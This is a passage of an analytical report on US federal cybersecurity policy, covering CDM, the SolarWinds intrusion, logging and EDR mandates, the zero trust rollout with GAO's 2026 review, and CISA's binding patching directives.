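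The next day, June 10, CISA issued a directive that changed the patching rules and added to agencies' inventory work. Agencies must continuously find every device of theirs that can be reached from outside their networks and label it by organization, environment, exposure and type, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*. The deadline is December 7, 2026, according to Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*. Agencies must also automate their reports on flaws through the CDM dashboard.

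In August, CISA asked companies about combining its security software purchases, an estimated $600 million a year, into a single contract that an outside firm might manage. It is also replacing CDM's list of approved products with a new product list and a catalog of technical capabilities, according to SC Media's *CISA explores single contract for cybersecurity software purchases* (2026). A central buyer could negotiate one price for all agencies, which some agencies had requested in GAO's survey.

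The White House requested $66 million more for CDM purchases in fiscal year 2027, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The same proposal would cut CISA's overall budget by more than $385 million, according to the professional association AFCEA. CISA has also lost about a third of its workforce since January 2025, according to CPO Magazine, and the extra tools may be of limited use if it has too few people to run them.

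Richard Grabowski, the CDM program's deputy manager, said of its pace in September, "We have to get faster" (Starks, 2026, *What's next for CISA's CDM program*). At the same event, Mike Duffy, the acting federal chief information security officer, warned against choosing a set of capabilities and leaving it unchanged for ten years.

### Results after thirteen years

The government now has a shared view of its civilian networks, which it lacked in 2012. Agencies have found devices they did not know were on their networks, and CISA no longer has to rely entirely on what each agency reports about itself. This should save time when a serious new flaw appears and CISA needs to find the affected machines.

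Errors in CDM data limit how agencies can use it. A dashboard that counts some machines twice can still help an agency find a vulnerable server, but it is much less useful for proving that no vulnerable or compromised machine remains.

Delivery has also been slow. Under the first schedule, network security tools were due to be working by June 2018. Seven years later, 21 of the 23 large agencies still had work to do on network security and data protection. CDM has largely succeeded if adoption means that an agency has tools and a dashboard, but most large agencies had not reached full deployment with reliable data by 2025.

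It is harder to say whether the result justifies a cost of around $10 billion. Without CDM, agencies would still have had to buy monitoring tools, probably at higher prices, and no public study estimates what they would have spent or how well they would have done. GAO asked the agencies whether CDM had produced a positive return on investment, but its report doesn't include their answers.

One recent project suggests that CISA can move faster with a different design. The CDM office now runs a central service that civilian agencies can use to analyze security logs. It went from an idea to its first users in less than a year, according to Grabowski's dates in MeriTalk's *CISA Looks to Scale SIEM as a Service Across Federal Agencies*. The service is still far from full coverage and too new to judge. But because CISA hosts and pays for it, agencies don't have to fit a contractor's tools into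 their own networks or find the money to keep them running, which are two of the main difficulties with CDM.

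## Detecting intruders: SolarWinds, logging and endpoint monitoring

In 2020, Russian intelligence officers got into nine federal agencies through an update to software that the agencies had bought and installed. Even a perfect inventory would not have revealed this intrusion, which reshaped federal detection policy.

In 2021, OMB responded with two memoranda on detection, one requiring agencies to keep much fuller logs and the other covering EDR on laptops and servers. Two years later, 16 of the 23 large civilian agencies reported meeting the EDR target, but only three had met the logging target.

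### The SolarWinds update

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software monitors and manages the devices on a network. Its chief executive said the break-in at the company began as early as January 2019, according to GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022). The intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, first put test code into Orion. In February 2020 they added malicious code to a file that SolarWinds unknowingly shipped in several genuine updates, which customers could download from late March to early June.

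After installation, the code stayed inactive for about two weeks to avoid detection. It then gathered information about the system and, on some networks, contacted servers that the intruders controlled. The intruders used this information to decide which victims to pursue. They could install more malware through the backdoor. They also used legitimate accounts, which made them look like ordinary users.

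SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a tainted update, but that the intruders compromised fewer than 100. This smaller group had high intelligence value and included nine federal agencies, according to a National Security Council official.

CISA's EINSTEIN system, which is supposed to detect and block attacks on agency networks, did not stop the SolarWinds intrusion. CISA officials told GAO in 2022 that EINSTEIN had proven effective against known threats. The malicious code was new and came inside an update from a trusted supplier, so EINSTEIN probably had nothing to match it against.

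The public warning came from FireEye, a security company. In November 2020 FireEye was investigating a break-in on its own network, after an alert that someone had registered a second phone for an employee's login. It traced the break-in to the Orion update and announced the finding in December. Microsoft also found the malicious software on its systems and said the intruders had viewed some of its source code.

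FireEye, whose business was catching intruders, did not notice the SolarWinds attackers until they were inside its own network. The case therefore does not by itself show that agencies were behind private companies.

The investigation exposed a clearer weakness at several agencies, which lacked the logs they needed to work out what the intruders had done, according to Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize ‘insight’ from cyber data logging* (2026). The first tainted updates had come out more than eight months before the public warning, so an agency that kept logs for only six months would already have lost its logs from that time. GAO warned that the intruders might still have hidden access to some networks, which is hard to rule out without good records.

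In March 2021, while agencies were still dealing with SolarWinds, Microsoft disclosed attacks on its Exchange email servers. The White House blamed hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security. The attackers installed small programs that gave them remote access even after a server's owner had patched the flaws they used to get in, so agencies had to search for intruders as well as patch.

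### The logging rule of 2021

President Biden's executive order of May 2021 called for better records of activity on federal systems, and OMB set the details in memorandum M-21-31 on August 27. OMB ranked types of logs by their usefulness for detecting threats and gave agencies two years to collect all of them. According to Mondaq's *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber Logging Requirements, Providing Clarity For Private Sector*, agencies had to keep priority logs for 12 months in active storage and another 18 months in "cold" storage, which is cheaper but slower to search.

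The memorandum set three tiers with separate deadlines. The last column shows where the 23 large civilian agencies stood in August 2023, according to GAO's *Federal Agencies Made Progress, but Need to Fully Implement Incident Response Requirements* (2023).

| Tier | Requirement | Deadline | Agencies at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, not effective | Most critical logging requirements not fully met | None | 17 |
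| 1, basic | Most critical requirements met | August 27, 2022 | 3 |
| 2, intermediate | Intermediate requirements also met | February 27, 2023 | 0 |
| 3, advanced | All requirements met | August 27, 2023 | 3 |

An agency stayed at tier 0 until all its systems met the tier 1 requirements, and one official said his agency was at tier 0 with 98 percent of that work done. So the 17 agencies at tier 0 may have had useful logs, and officials said they had made progress since 2021. But tier 1 covered only the most important logs, and these agencies were already a year late in reaching it.

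The three agencies that reached tier 3 were the Department of Agriculture, the National Science Foundation and the Small Business Administration. Officials at Agriculture and the Small Business Administration credited work that had begun before the August 2021 memorandum. Agriculture had been consolidating its security operations centers, the teams that watch for attacks, under an OMB memorandum from fiscal year 2018. Counting from August 2021 therefore understates how long some of the fastest agencies took.

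Among the other agencies, seven estimated that they would reach tier 3 between fiscal years 2024 and 2026, and ten gave no updated date.

The logging results also make some agencies' incident-response ratings look generous, because even a well-rehearsed response team needs logs, and these agencies lacked some of them. For fiscal year 2022, inspectors general had rated 15 of the 23 agencies at Level 4 or higher for responding to incidents. Nine of those 15 were at logging tier 0 in August 2023, including the Justice Department, which had received the top rating of Level 5.

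GAO recommended that 19 agencies fully implement the logging requirements. In May 2026, almost three years after the final deadline, GAO still listed all 19 recommendations as open. It said the agencies had not provided enough evidence to close them, so some may have finished without proving it.

OPM had not finished, since many of its systems still did not meet even tier 1 in 2025. Its Office of the Inspector General also reported that OPM was not sending logs to its central analysis tool for use in investigations.

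### Why logging is slow

Storage is the most obvious problem. An official at one agency told GAO that the agency collected over 7 terabytes of log data a day and would have to collect 70 to comply. At that rate, a year of logs would take up more than 25,000 terabytes. Seventeen of the 23 agencies said they needed more storage.

Old systems are harder to fix. Twelve agencies cited gaps in their technology or complications such as legacy systems. An old application may record that someone logged in but not which files they opened, and adding file-access logging can mean rewriting software that few people still understand.

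Agencies also need people to manage the data and investigate alerts. Eight of the 23 cited staffing as an obstacle to meeting the logging rule, and one official estimated that the team handling the data would have to triple. Six agencies had vacancies in their security operations centers.

More storage does not guarantee useful logs. CISA warns in its 2026 logging guide that a system can send all its logs and still be useless in an incident, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* (2026). The data may arrive too late, have unreliable timestamps or lack details investigators need. Sending all logs to one analysis platform also becomes expensive as volume grows.

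The deadlines did not fit the federal budget cycle either. OMB issued the rule in August 2021, when agencies were preparing budgets for the fiscal year beginning in October 2022. An agency that requested money for logging in that budget could not have received it until after the tier 1 deadline. Officials at 17 agencies cited funding or resource constraints. One agency estimated that it would need more than nine years to comply unless it got enough additional money for contractors.

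The storage figures make the agencies' complaint about money believable, even though agencies have an obvious interest in making it. OMB could have made the rule easier to meet by arranging central funding or spreading the deadlines over several budget years.

The government found ways to lower some of the costs. Federal News Network reported that in 2024, the year after hackers stole government email from Microsoft's cloud, CISA and Microsoft tested free access to more detailed logs with a few agencies and later extended it to all of them. CISA's central log-analysis service could help too.

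### The replacement rule of 2026

On May 22, 2026, OMB rescinded M-21-31. OMB director Russell Vought (2026) wrote in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* that some of M-21-31's requirements had proved "neither operationally feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies." He also credited the rule with improving agencies' basic capabilities.

The new rule requires agencies to keep logs immediately searchable for at least six months and retrievable for a full year, though retrieval may require moving data out of an archive first.

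The shorter period will save money, but it could hurt investigations of intruders who go undetected for a long time. OPM took about 20 months to learn of its first intruder. An agency that kept logs for only a year would have lost those from about the first eight months of that intrusion. The old rule's 30 months would have covered all of it, if OPM had collected the right logs.

The new rule also scores each system separately. To reach a given level, a system must meet requirements in five areas, including how many of its devices and programs appear in the agency's central inventory and how many of those have the required logs. The deadlines run from the release of CISA's logging guide on August 20, 2026.

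| Level | Share of assets in the inventory | Share of inventoried assets with required logs | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 50% | December 18, 2026 |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | February 16, 2027 |
| 3 | 90% | 90% | July 6, 2027 |
| 4 | 95% | 95% | None |

Agencies will report the percentage of their systems at each level. This is fairer than the old scoring because an agency with 98 percent of its systems ready can now get credit for them.

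The percentages are less demanding than they look because logs have to cover only a share of the assets in the inventory. A system could reach Level 1 with logs from as little as 35 percent of its actual devices and programs, and Level 3 with 81 percent. The scores also depend on the accuracy of the inventories, and most large agencies reported problems with theirs in 2025.

The rule is also inconsistent about log storage. Its baseline requires six months of searchable logs, but its Level 3 standard requires only three. The scoring does not include the six-month requirement until Level 4, which has no deadline.

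Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, criticized OMB for withdrawing the old rule before CISA had written the new guidance. He told CyberScoop that for six months or more, agencies would have a reason not to budget for logging or prioritize it. Leiserson worked on cybersecurity in the Biden White House, but his estimate fits the schedule, since no agency has to reach any level of the new scale until almost seven months after OMB withdrew the old rule.

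The old budget problem may also recur under the new rule. Congress was already considering the president's budget for fiscal year 2027 when OMB issued the rule, and the Level 3 deadline falls before fiscal year 2028 begins. Agencies will mostly have to comply with money they requested before they knew the requirements. The lighter storage rules should help, but 320 days is a short time to reach Level 3 when most agencies failed to reach the old tier 1 in two years.

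The first test comes on November 18, when agencies' logging plans are due.

### Endpoint detection and response

SolarWinds also showed the value of monitoring individual machines. A sensor at the edge of the network monitors traffic going in and out, but endpoint detection and response (EDR) software can detect a trusted program on a server behaving strangely, for instance by launching a program it has never used before. EDR would not necessarily have caught the SolarWinds intruders, however, since they got into the network of FireEye, which sold endpoint security software.

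Biden's 2021 order required civilian agencies to adopt EDR, and OMB issued memorandum M-22-01 on October 8, 2021. Agencies had 90 days to either give CISA access to their existing EDR tools or discuss future options with CISA. They also had to work with CISA to identify gaps in their coverage.

The 90-day duty mainly required agencies to begin cooperating with CISA. An agency without a suitable tool could comply by talking to CISA, and agencies were not expected to have EDR on every laptop by January 2022. OMB later set a firmer target, requiring agencies to report EDR on at least 80 percent of government-issued equipment by the end of September 2023.

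By March 2023, all 23 large civilian agencies had chosen a tool and started to deploy it. In August, 16 of them reported reaching the target of 80 percent of their equipment, according to GAO. These figures measure deployment, not just purchases, but an agency can meet the target with up to a fifth of its equipment unprotected.

CISA missed some of its deadlines. OMB gave it 180 days, until April 2022, to write a guide to deploying EDR. CISA published the guide that December.

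Agencies still made much faster progress on EDR than on logging, though OMB issued the two memoranda six weeks apart. Part of the difference comes from the targets, since 80 percent coverage was enough for EDR but a single unfinished system could keep an agency at logging tier 0. EDR is probably also easier to adopt, because an agency can install the same program on thousands of similar laptops, while logging may require separate work on each old application.

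Money probably mattered as well. Congress gave CISA $650 million for cybersecurity in the American Rescue Plan Act of 2021, and CISA set aside $257 million of it to help agencies with CDM and EDR. The White House requested another $73 million for EDR in fiscal year 2023. Agencies had help paying for EDR in the same two years that many said they lacked money for logging.

OMB also wanted CISA to see what the EDR tools found across the government. If intruders used the same method against ten agencies and only one noticed, CISA could use its access to the other agencies' tools to search for that method without waiting for each agency to investigate. CISA built a program for this called the Persistent Access Capability.

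Few agencies had joined it by March 2025, more than three years after the 90-day deadline. GAO's *Network Monitoring Program Needs Further Guidance and Actions* (2025) reported that CISA had fully connected five of the large agencies and partly connected another five. Many agencies had EDR on most of their machines, but CISA still could not search for intruders across all of them.

CISA's limited authority is part of the problem. OMB's memorandum told agencies to give CISA access to their EDR tools, but DHS told GAO that CISA could not force an agency to join the program. GAO therefore recommended only that CISA bring in willing agencies. DHS expected to finish this by January 30, 2026, but GAO still listed the recommendation as open in May.

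An agency may have good reasons to hesitate before allowing outside access to its EDR tools. The tools can collect sensitive information about what employees do, and outside access creates another account that an intruder could steal. But SolarWinds affected several agencies at once, and that kind of attack is hard to trace if each agency can see only its own machines.

### Supplier attestations

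Logging and EDR help an agency find an intruder who is already inside. After SolarWinds, OMB also tried to reduce the chance that a supplier would deliver malicious code. In September 2022 it issued memorandum M-22-18, which told agencies to get software producers to state that they followed secure development practices. The rule generally let producers vouch for themselves without an outside inspection.

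OMB withdrew this memorandum and a companion, M-23-16, on January 23, 2026, a little over three years after the rule began. Brown wrote in *OMB rescinds secure software development mandate* that the attestation requirement had created some uncertainty.

An attestation alone probably would not have prevented the SolarWinds attack. SolarWinds did not know that intruders had changed its software, so it could have signed the statement in good faith. The requirement might still have helped if it made companies examine how they build and test their updates, or made executives nervous about signing something false.

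Agencies now decide which assurances to require, so they can ask for stronger evidence from the suppliers that matter most, such as those whose software has wide access to their networks. That could work better than collecting the same form from every supplier. But each agency needs staff who can assess its suppliers, and a small agency has much less power than OMB to make a large software company answer its questions.

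## The zero trust mandate of 2021 and its results

Logging and EDR help an agency notice an intruder, and zero trust architecture limits how much the intruder can reach before then. President Biden ordered agencies to plan for zero trust in May 2021, and OMB gave them until the end of September 2024 to meet a first set of goals. Google had already adopted a version of it for its own staff.

### One request, five checks

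The older design relies on a perimeter. An employee at home logs in to the agency's virtual private network, and her computer can then reach file servers, databases and internal websites across the agency. Some of these require another password, but others accept any computer on the network. An intruder who steals her network password gets the same access and can search for weakly protected machines. OPM was partly exposed in this way in 2014, because none of its major applications required a smart card.

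Zero trust assumes that an intruder may already be on the network. NIST's official definition, which CISA's *Zero Trust Maturity Model* (2023) repeats, calls for a least-privilege decision on each request "in the face of a network viewed as compromised."

*Moving the U.S. Government Toward Zero Trust Cybersecurity Principles* (Young, 2022), the memorandum known as M-22-09, directed agencies to work toward zero trust in five areas, which CISA calls pillars.

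- Identity: The examiner signs in through the agency's central identity system with a smart card or a security key. If a phishing email sends her to a copy of the login page, the key will not produce a login that works on the real one. The identity system also draws on personnel records, so it can close her account when she leaves.
- Device: The system checks that the agency knows her laptop and that its patches are up to date. A thief who has her credentials but uses another computer can fail at this point.
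- Network: Her laptop gets an encrypted connection to the benefits application and nothing else. The payroll system is in a separate zone, so malware on her laptop can't simply move across to it.
- Application: The benefits application decides what she may do. Her role might let her read claims from her region but not change where payments go.
- Data: The file has a label marking it as sensitive, and a rule stops her from sharing it outside her office. When the application decrypts the file, a separate system records the event. That record survives even if an intruder has taken over the application.

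The checks continue after she opens the file. If her account starts requesting thousands of records, the system can make her log in again, restrict her access or cut her off.

A stolen password is much less useful to an intruder under this design, but other attacks are still possible. Someone who takes control of the examiner's laptop while she is working can do anything she is allowed to do until the agency notices. An intruder can also pretend to be an employee who has lost her card and ask to recover the account. OMB wanted agencies to make recovery difficult, for example by checking the person's identity face to face or by live video. The central identity system also becomes a more attractive target, because whoever controls it can pose as anyone.

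### What the order and the strategy required

The White House's *Executive Order 14028* (2021) gave each agency head 60 days to write a plan for zero trust. The plan had to include a schedule and draw on NIST's migration steps. The order also set the 180-day deadline for adopting multi-factor authentication and encrypting data, both in storage and in transit.

Agencies had to write these plans before OMB told them what it wanted. The 60 days ended in July 2021, and OMB released a draft strategy that September and the final version, M-22-09, in January 2022. Agencies then had another 60 days to revise their plans.

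| Area | Goal for the end of fiscal year 2024 | Earlier deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Staff, contractors and partners use phishing-resistant login for applications | January 2023: offer it to the public too; drop rules requiring special characters and regular password changes |
| Devices | A complete inventory, and EDR deployed widely | |
| Networks | Encrypt web traffic and address lookups; begin dividing the network into isolated parts | March 2022: submit a plan for the division |
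| Applications | Test applications rigorously, with help from outside specialists | September 2022: accept reports of flaws from the public; January 2023: open one internal application to the internet |
| Data | Begin labeling sensitive documents automatically; record attempts to decrypt data in the cloud | May 2022: choose the first categories of sensitive document |

The login rule was the most demanding. For routine access by staff, contractors and partners, agencies had to stop accepting texted codes, other one-time codes and phone approval prompts, all of which are open to phishing. They also had to enforce the stronger login at each application, a step the 2015 sprint had left largely undone.

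To improve security, OMB required each agency to open one internal system of moderate impact to the internet, and suggested practicing on a less important one first. OMB reasoned that an application protected only by the agency's network is defenseless once an intruder gets onto that network. If the application can run safely on the open internet, it doesn't need the network's protection.

Encrypting traffic inside an agency makes intruders harder to detect, because security teams often look for them by reading unencrypted traffic. An agency can install devices that decrypt traffic for inspection, but those devices can have flaws, and an intruder who steals a key that decrypts all the agency's traffic can read everything. OMB advised agencies to reserve deep inspection for places such as applications that hold sensitive data and have few, predictable users. Elsewhere, agencies could look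 for unusual patterns in the information that encryption leaves visible. OMB left email out of the encryption requirement because it saw no reliable way to encrypt messages between any sender and any recipient.

Some of the other goals were modest. Agencies only had to begin isolating parts of their networks, and OMB asked only for initial automation in labeling data because the technology was still maturing. OMB's *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* (2022) described the aim as "a shared baseline of early zero trust maturity." An agency could therefore have met every goal on time with most of the work still ahead.

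OMB did little to solve the funding problem. It told agencies to pay for the work in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 from existing funds or from sources such as the Technology Modernization Fund, a central pool for improving government systems. It asked for a budget estimate only for fiscal year 2024, so agencies that needed new appropriations could expect them no earlier than the last twelve months before the deadline.

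### How CISA's maturity model works

CISA's maturity model grades an agency separately on each of the five pillars, from Traditional through Initial and Advanced to Optimal. As an agency moves up, the main change is from manual work to automated decisions.

At the Traditional stage, someone sets the examiner's permissions when creating her account and doesn't revisit them. At the Initial stage, the agency makes some adjustments later. At the Advanced stage, her permissions change with the risk, so she might lose access to sensitive files if her laptop misses a patch. At the Optimal stage, the system automatically gives her only the access each task requires, when she needs it, and removes it afterward.

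CISA warns that the work gets harder at each stage and may take years. This is partly because the pillars can advance separately at first but have to work together later. An application can't respond to a device's missing patch unless the device-monitoring tools send it that information. Many older systems also check users' permissions rarely and against fixed rules, so agencies have to spend money changing those systems before they can respond to such information.

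The model is useful for planning but limited as a measure of security. Agencies grade themselves. The grades also describe how a system is built, so an agency can reach a high stage without testing its defenses against a skilled attacker.

As agencies prepared to update their plans, Brandy Sanchez, who led CISA's zero trust work, said the updates would bring some accountability but were "not to grade agencies," according to Federal News Network's *Agencies prep for next phase of 'zero trust' cyber upgrades*. The decision not to grade them may have encouraged agencies to be candid, but it also made it harder for outsiders to learn which ones had met the deadline.

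### The executive orders of 2025

The mandate survived a change of president. In a January 2025 order (Federal Register, 2025), Biden added to the measures of 2021 and named China as the most active and persistent cyber threat to the United States. The day before, OMB had told agencies to keep raising the maturity of their zero trust work and said it would keep aligning the yearly FISMA questions with that work.

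President Donald Trump revised the policy on June 6, 2025. According to Carahsoft's *Executive Order 14028*, his order dropped software attestation and reporting duties that Biden had added in January, but kept the 2021 order's core requirements and focus on zero trust. Carahsoft sells technology to the government and has an interest in the mandate continuing. But CISA was still measuring agencies' progress under M-22-09 in November 2026, which supports Carahsoft's account.

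### Results at the deadline

Defense Daily's *Most Federal Agencies Expect To Meet Deadline For Zero Trust Security Goals* describes a survey in which more than 60 percent of agencies expected to meet the goals by the deadline at the end of September 2024, and another 21 percent expected to meet most of them. General Dynamics Information Technology, a government contractor, commissioned it. The survey is weak evidence of what agencies achieved because it recorded their expectations.

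OMB was vague about the results. In January 2025, more than three months after the deadline, Young credited agencies with "increasing deployment of critical security tools" but gave no percentage. In 2015, the White House was more specific, publishing the share of users with strong login before and after that year's sprint.

The 2015 measure would no longer be enough, however. It counted users, so an employee who logged in to the network with a smart card could count even if every application on it accepted a password. The share of systems that enforce strong login is now more relevant. OMB probably has this figure for the large agencies, since they report on it every quarter.

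Audits of individual agencies give a partial picture of login and encryption. OPM, for example, had phishing-resistant login on its public-facing systems in fiscal year 2025 but still had gaps in its encryption, almost four years after Biden's 180-day deadline.

The device goal has clearer results, and they are poor. M-22-09 called for a complete inventory of every device an agency operates. OMB later set a deadline of September 2024 for inventories of connected equipment such as building controls, environmental sensors and laboratory instruments. An intruder can use a badly secured sensor to enter the network. Two years after the deadline, 15 of 22 large civilian agencies had such an inventory, and only seven had met all the requirements for maintaining and reporting on it, according to MeriTalk's *GAO*. CDM, which OMB had expected to support zero trust, was also still unfinished at most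 large agencies in 2025.

### GAO's review of the plans

GAO published the broadest review of the mandate on November 18, 2026. It compared the zero trust plans of 22 large civilian agencies with selected guidance from OMB and NIST. As of August 2026, five agencies had fully addressed that guidance. GAO made 40 recommendations to the other 17.

FedScoop's *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* lists the five as the departments of Labor, Transportation and Veterans Affairs, the General Services Administration and the Social Security Administration. The headline overstates the finding, because GAO graded agencies' plans and related documents and did not test how much of the design they had in operation.

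Nearly all the agencies had a zero trust plan. Twenty had a fully developed one, NASA had a partial one, and the Department of Health and Human Services had no central plan. But several agencies' plans did not fully identify the "actors" on their networks, which in NIST's guidance include software accounts that log in to systems as well as people. Other plans did not specify who was responsible for each part of the work, or how the agency would extend zero trust beyond the first systems.

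The most serious gap was in how agencies documented their most important systems. OMB had told agencies to document the maturity of all their high-value assets and high-impact systems. Thirteen agencies had done so, six had done it in part, and three had not done it at all. Leaders at the latter nine could not get a full picture of how well their agencies were protecting their most important data. One of the nine was the Department of Homeland Security, which had not finished grading its systems on the scale that its own component, CISA, had written for federal agencies.

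Biden's order gave agencies 60 days to produce a plan, but more than five years later only five had one that satisfied GAO on every point. This somewhat overstates the delay, because GAO judged the plans partly against guidance published after 2021. But the order itself told agencies to include NIST's steps where appropriate, and one of the first is to identify the people, accounts and equipment on the network.

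Agencies blamed limited staff and funding, among other reasons. Thirteen of the 17 agreed with the recommendations, and the other four neither agreed nor disagreed.

### CISA's more favorable account

The next day, Greg Bird, a deputy associate director at CISA, gave a much more positive assessment at a conference. He said that 90 percent of large agencies and about 87 percent of the rest of the government had started the work by September 2026. MeriTalk quoted him describing the large agencies as "well on their way towards an optimal level of deployment." Bird also said that 20 of the Defense Department's 24 major technology programs, which have a 2027 target, had begun by 2025.

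Both accounts can be true because GAO graded plans and Bird described deployment. An agency can install strong login, EDR and encrypted connections without writing down how they fit together, or write an excellent plan and carry out little of it.

GAO counted the Transportation Department among its five successes, but Bird cited the Federal Aviation Administration, which is part of that department, as an example of an agency whose old technology holds back zero trust. Conversely, the Department of Agriculture was at the top logging tier in 2023, but GAO still found gaps in its zero trust planning three years later.

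An earlier GAO review also suggests that improving a plan is much easier than changing a network. In November 2022, GAO recommended that the Secret Service update its zero trust plan, which predated M-22-09, and move its public-facing systems to a newer internet protocol with better security features. The Secret Service had updated the plan by January 2023. Three years later, GAO was still waiting for evidence that the agency had finished moving its systems. Agencies may close many of the 40 new recommendations quickly, but doing so won't necessarily make their systems safer.

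The plans still matter. GAO was concerned that managers without a complete plan would not know where to send money and staff. This seems right, particularly for an agency that doesn't know which of its most sensitive systems are furthest behind.

Bird's 90 percent also implies that about two large agencies had not properly begun, two years after the deadline for meeting OMB's first goals. "Well on their way" is too vague to show which of CISA's four stages an agency has reached, and nine of the 22 agencies GAO reviewed had not fully documented their stage for their most important systems. The figure suggests only that most agencies have some zero trust tools in use.

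### Evidence that zero trust stops attacks

GAO's count and CISA's percentage don't measure whether agencies have become harder to attack. Bird acknowledged the problem and urged agencies to show that their controls work, not just that they exist. He wanted agencies to judge themselves by how little an intruder can accomplish and how quickly they can contain the damage.

An agency could measure this by giving authorized hackers an ordinary employee's password and laptop, then recording how many applications they can reach and how long the security team takes to stop them. Repeating the exercise each year could show whether the agency's spending on zero trust was making a difference. The results would also be easier to compare across agencies than maturity stages, although agencies would have good reason to keep the details secret.

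A network that blocks everything except approved connections should give an intruder fewer places to go. It also produces less unexpected activity for analysts to investigate, according to Jason Garbis, who helps lead a zero trust group at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. But both benefits depend on the agency applying the rules nearly everywhere. If one old application still accepts connections from anywhere on the network, an intruder can attack that application first.

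### Health and Human Services

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) received six of GAO's 40 recommendations, including one to write a department-wide plan. HHS officials told GAO that the department is a large federation of agencies, and that they track zero trust across those agencies instead of planning it centrally.

HHS went through its systems one by one and used the results to build its own zero trust maturity model, Federal News Network reported. It also introduced a scorecard for its operating divisions. Jennifer Wendel, the deputy chief information officer, said the divisions were at different levels of maturity and the scorecard would let each move at its own pace, according to MeriTalk.

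Some parts of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) have made considerable progress. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees health coverage for more than 160 million people, is combining its separate identity systems into one and has centralized its security logs, according to FedTech's *Zero-Trust Strategies Help Federal Agencies Improve Visibility and Control* (2026). CMS is also deploying endpoint detection and response (EDR) tools.

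CMS's hardest problem was that its many software developers, both employees and partners, were used to broad access to the network. The agency now restricts them to specific applications or parts of the network. This is a real change in how the agency works, and it matters because developers can often alter the systems they work on. However, the account comes largely from a CMS official speaking to a magazine owned by a technology seller, and it includes no test of the new controls.

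The HHS inspector general's office has also modernized its own security. It used money from the Technology Modernization Fund to set up round-the-clock monitoring, a new identity system and cloud-based networking, according to the fund's *Securing public health information with mature zero trust*.

Progress across HHS as a whole is much less even. The inspector general found that the department had taken steps to consolidate its cybersecurity, but that progress was "often still dependent on each division and program," as quoted in TechTarget's *OIG calls on HHS to strengthen cybersecurity across divisions*. In 2025 GAO counted 82 open technology recommendations to HHS, 49 of them concerning its component agencies, and warned that the department could not see all the connected devices on its networks.

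Responsibility for security at HHS has been unclear for some time. Auditors had earlier asked the department to specify whether headquarters, the divisions or both should carry out each security requirement, according to a summary by HealthITSecurity. In its 2026 review, GAO also asked HHS to document roles and responsibilities.

HHS funds the 988 suicide and crisis line, which an outside organization administers. A ransomware attack interrupted the service for several hours in 2022. In 2026 the administrator required two-factor login on the platforms it managed, but it still made users change their passwords regularly and include special characters, according to FedScoop's *HHS suicide, crisis lifeline needs cybersecurity improvements, watchdog finds*. OMB's memo M-22-09 had told agencies to drop both rules by January 2023 because they lead people to choose weaker passwords. The memo may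 not bind an outside administrator directly, but HHS could have written the newer rule into its agreement, which covered only three of the ten areas of security that HHS considers essential.

HHS has a reasonable case for letting its divisions set their own pace. CMS would gain little by waiting for a smaller division to catch up, and a single plan for such varied organizations could easily become too general to be useful. But the divisions share data and some systems, so a weak one can put the others at risk. Without slowing CMS down, HHS could require a short central plan that lists the most sensitive systems, how well each is protected, and which official is responsible for it.

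## Patching under binding directives

OMB's zero trust strategy gave agencies more than two years to reach broad goals. CISA's much narrower patching orders name a particular software flaw and set a deadline for fixing it, usually within weeks. Patching is also the practice where agencies can best claim to be faster than other organizations.

Installing a patch can take longer than it sounds because someone has to find every affected machine, check that the patch doesn't break other software, and often take a service offline.

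### From months to two weeks

In May 2015, a month after OPM discovered its second intruder, the Department of Homeland Security issued its first binding operational directive. The department had found that agencies were taking 200 to 300 days to fix flaws, and it gave them 30 days to fix critical ones on internet-facing systems. In 2019 CISA cut that limit to 15 days and gave agencies 30 days to fix high-severity flaws on internet-facing systems.

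Both orders relied on severity scores, which estimate how much harm a flaw could do but not whether anyone is using it. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the directive that followed in 2021, estimated that attackers had publicly exploited less than 4 percent of known flaws. Attackers also combine minor flaws, using one to get into a network and another to gain more control. An agency that patched strictly by severity could therefore leave exploited flaws open for weeks while it fixed ones that no attacker was using.

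The 2021 directive created the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. CISA lists a flaw if it has a standard identifying number, reliable evidence shows that attackers have used it, and it has a clear remedy, such as a vendor's update. Agencies normally had two weeks to fix a listed flaw, or six months if its number was assigned before 2021. CISA could shorten these limits in an emergency. The directive covered both internal and internet-facing systems, including those that contractors ran for an agency.

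CISA grants no waivers. An agency that can't patch a machine in time must take it off the network or, in some cases, isolate it from other systems. Agencies report their progress through the CDM dashboards. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, the 2021 directive did not penalize agencies that missed a deadline. But CISA also scans agencies' systems from the internet, so it doesn't have to rely on agencies' reports to know whether those systems are patched.

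Even a two-week limit is too slow to prevent the first attacks on many flaws. CISA estimates that 42 percent of the flaws that attackers exploit are in use on the day they become public, and half are in use within two days. The limit can still reduce the number of agencies that are vulnerable when attackers move on from their first targets.

CISA can issue an emergency directive when patching under a binding directive would be too slow. In December 2020 it used one to make agencies disconnect the affected SolarWinds Orion products.

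### Agencies against other organizations

The main public evidence that the directives worked comes from a 2024 study by Bitsight, a company that sells security ratings. Bitsight observes organizations' systems from the internet to see when a listed flaw is present and when it disappears, and it compared those dates with CISA's deadlines. Agencies bound by the directives were 63 percent more likely than other organizations to meet a deadline. Across all the organizations, only 40 percent of fixes were on time.

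These numbers suggest that agencies met roughly 65 percent of their deadlines, if other organizations met about 40 percent. The estimate is rough because the two published figures may not count fixes in the same way. It would mean that agencies did much better than other organizations but still missed about a third of their compulsory deadlines.

The study covers only systems visible from the internet. CISA scans those systems too, so agencies have more reason to patch them promptly than to patch an internal database. The comparison is somewhat unfair to companies, which had no duty to meet CISA's dates. Bitsight earns money from organizations that worry about their security, so it has a reason to emphasize late patching but no obvious reason to make the government look good.

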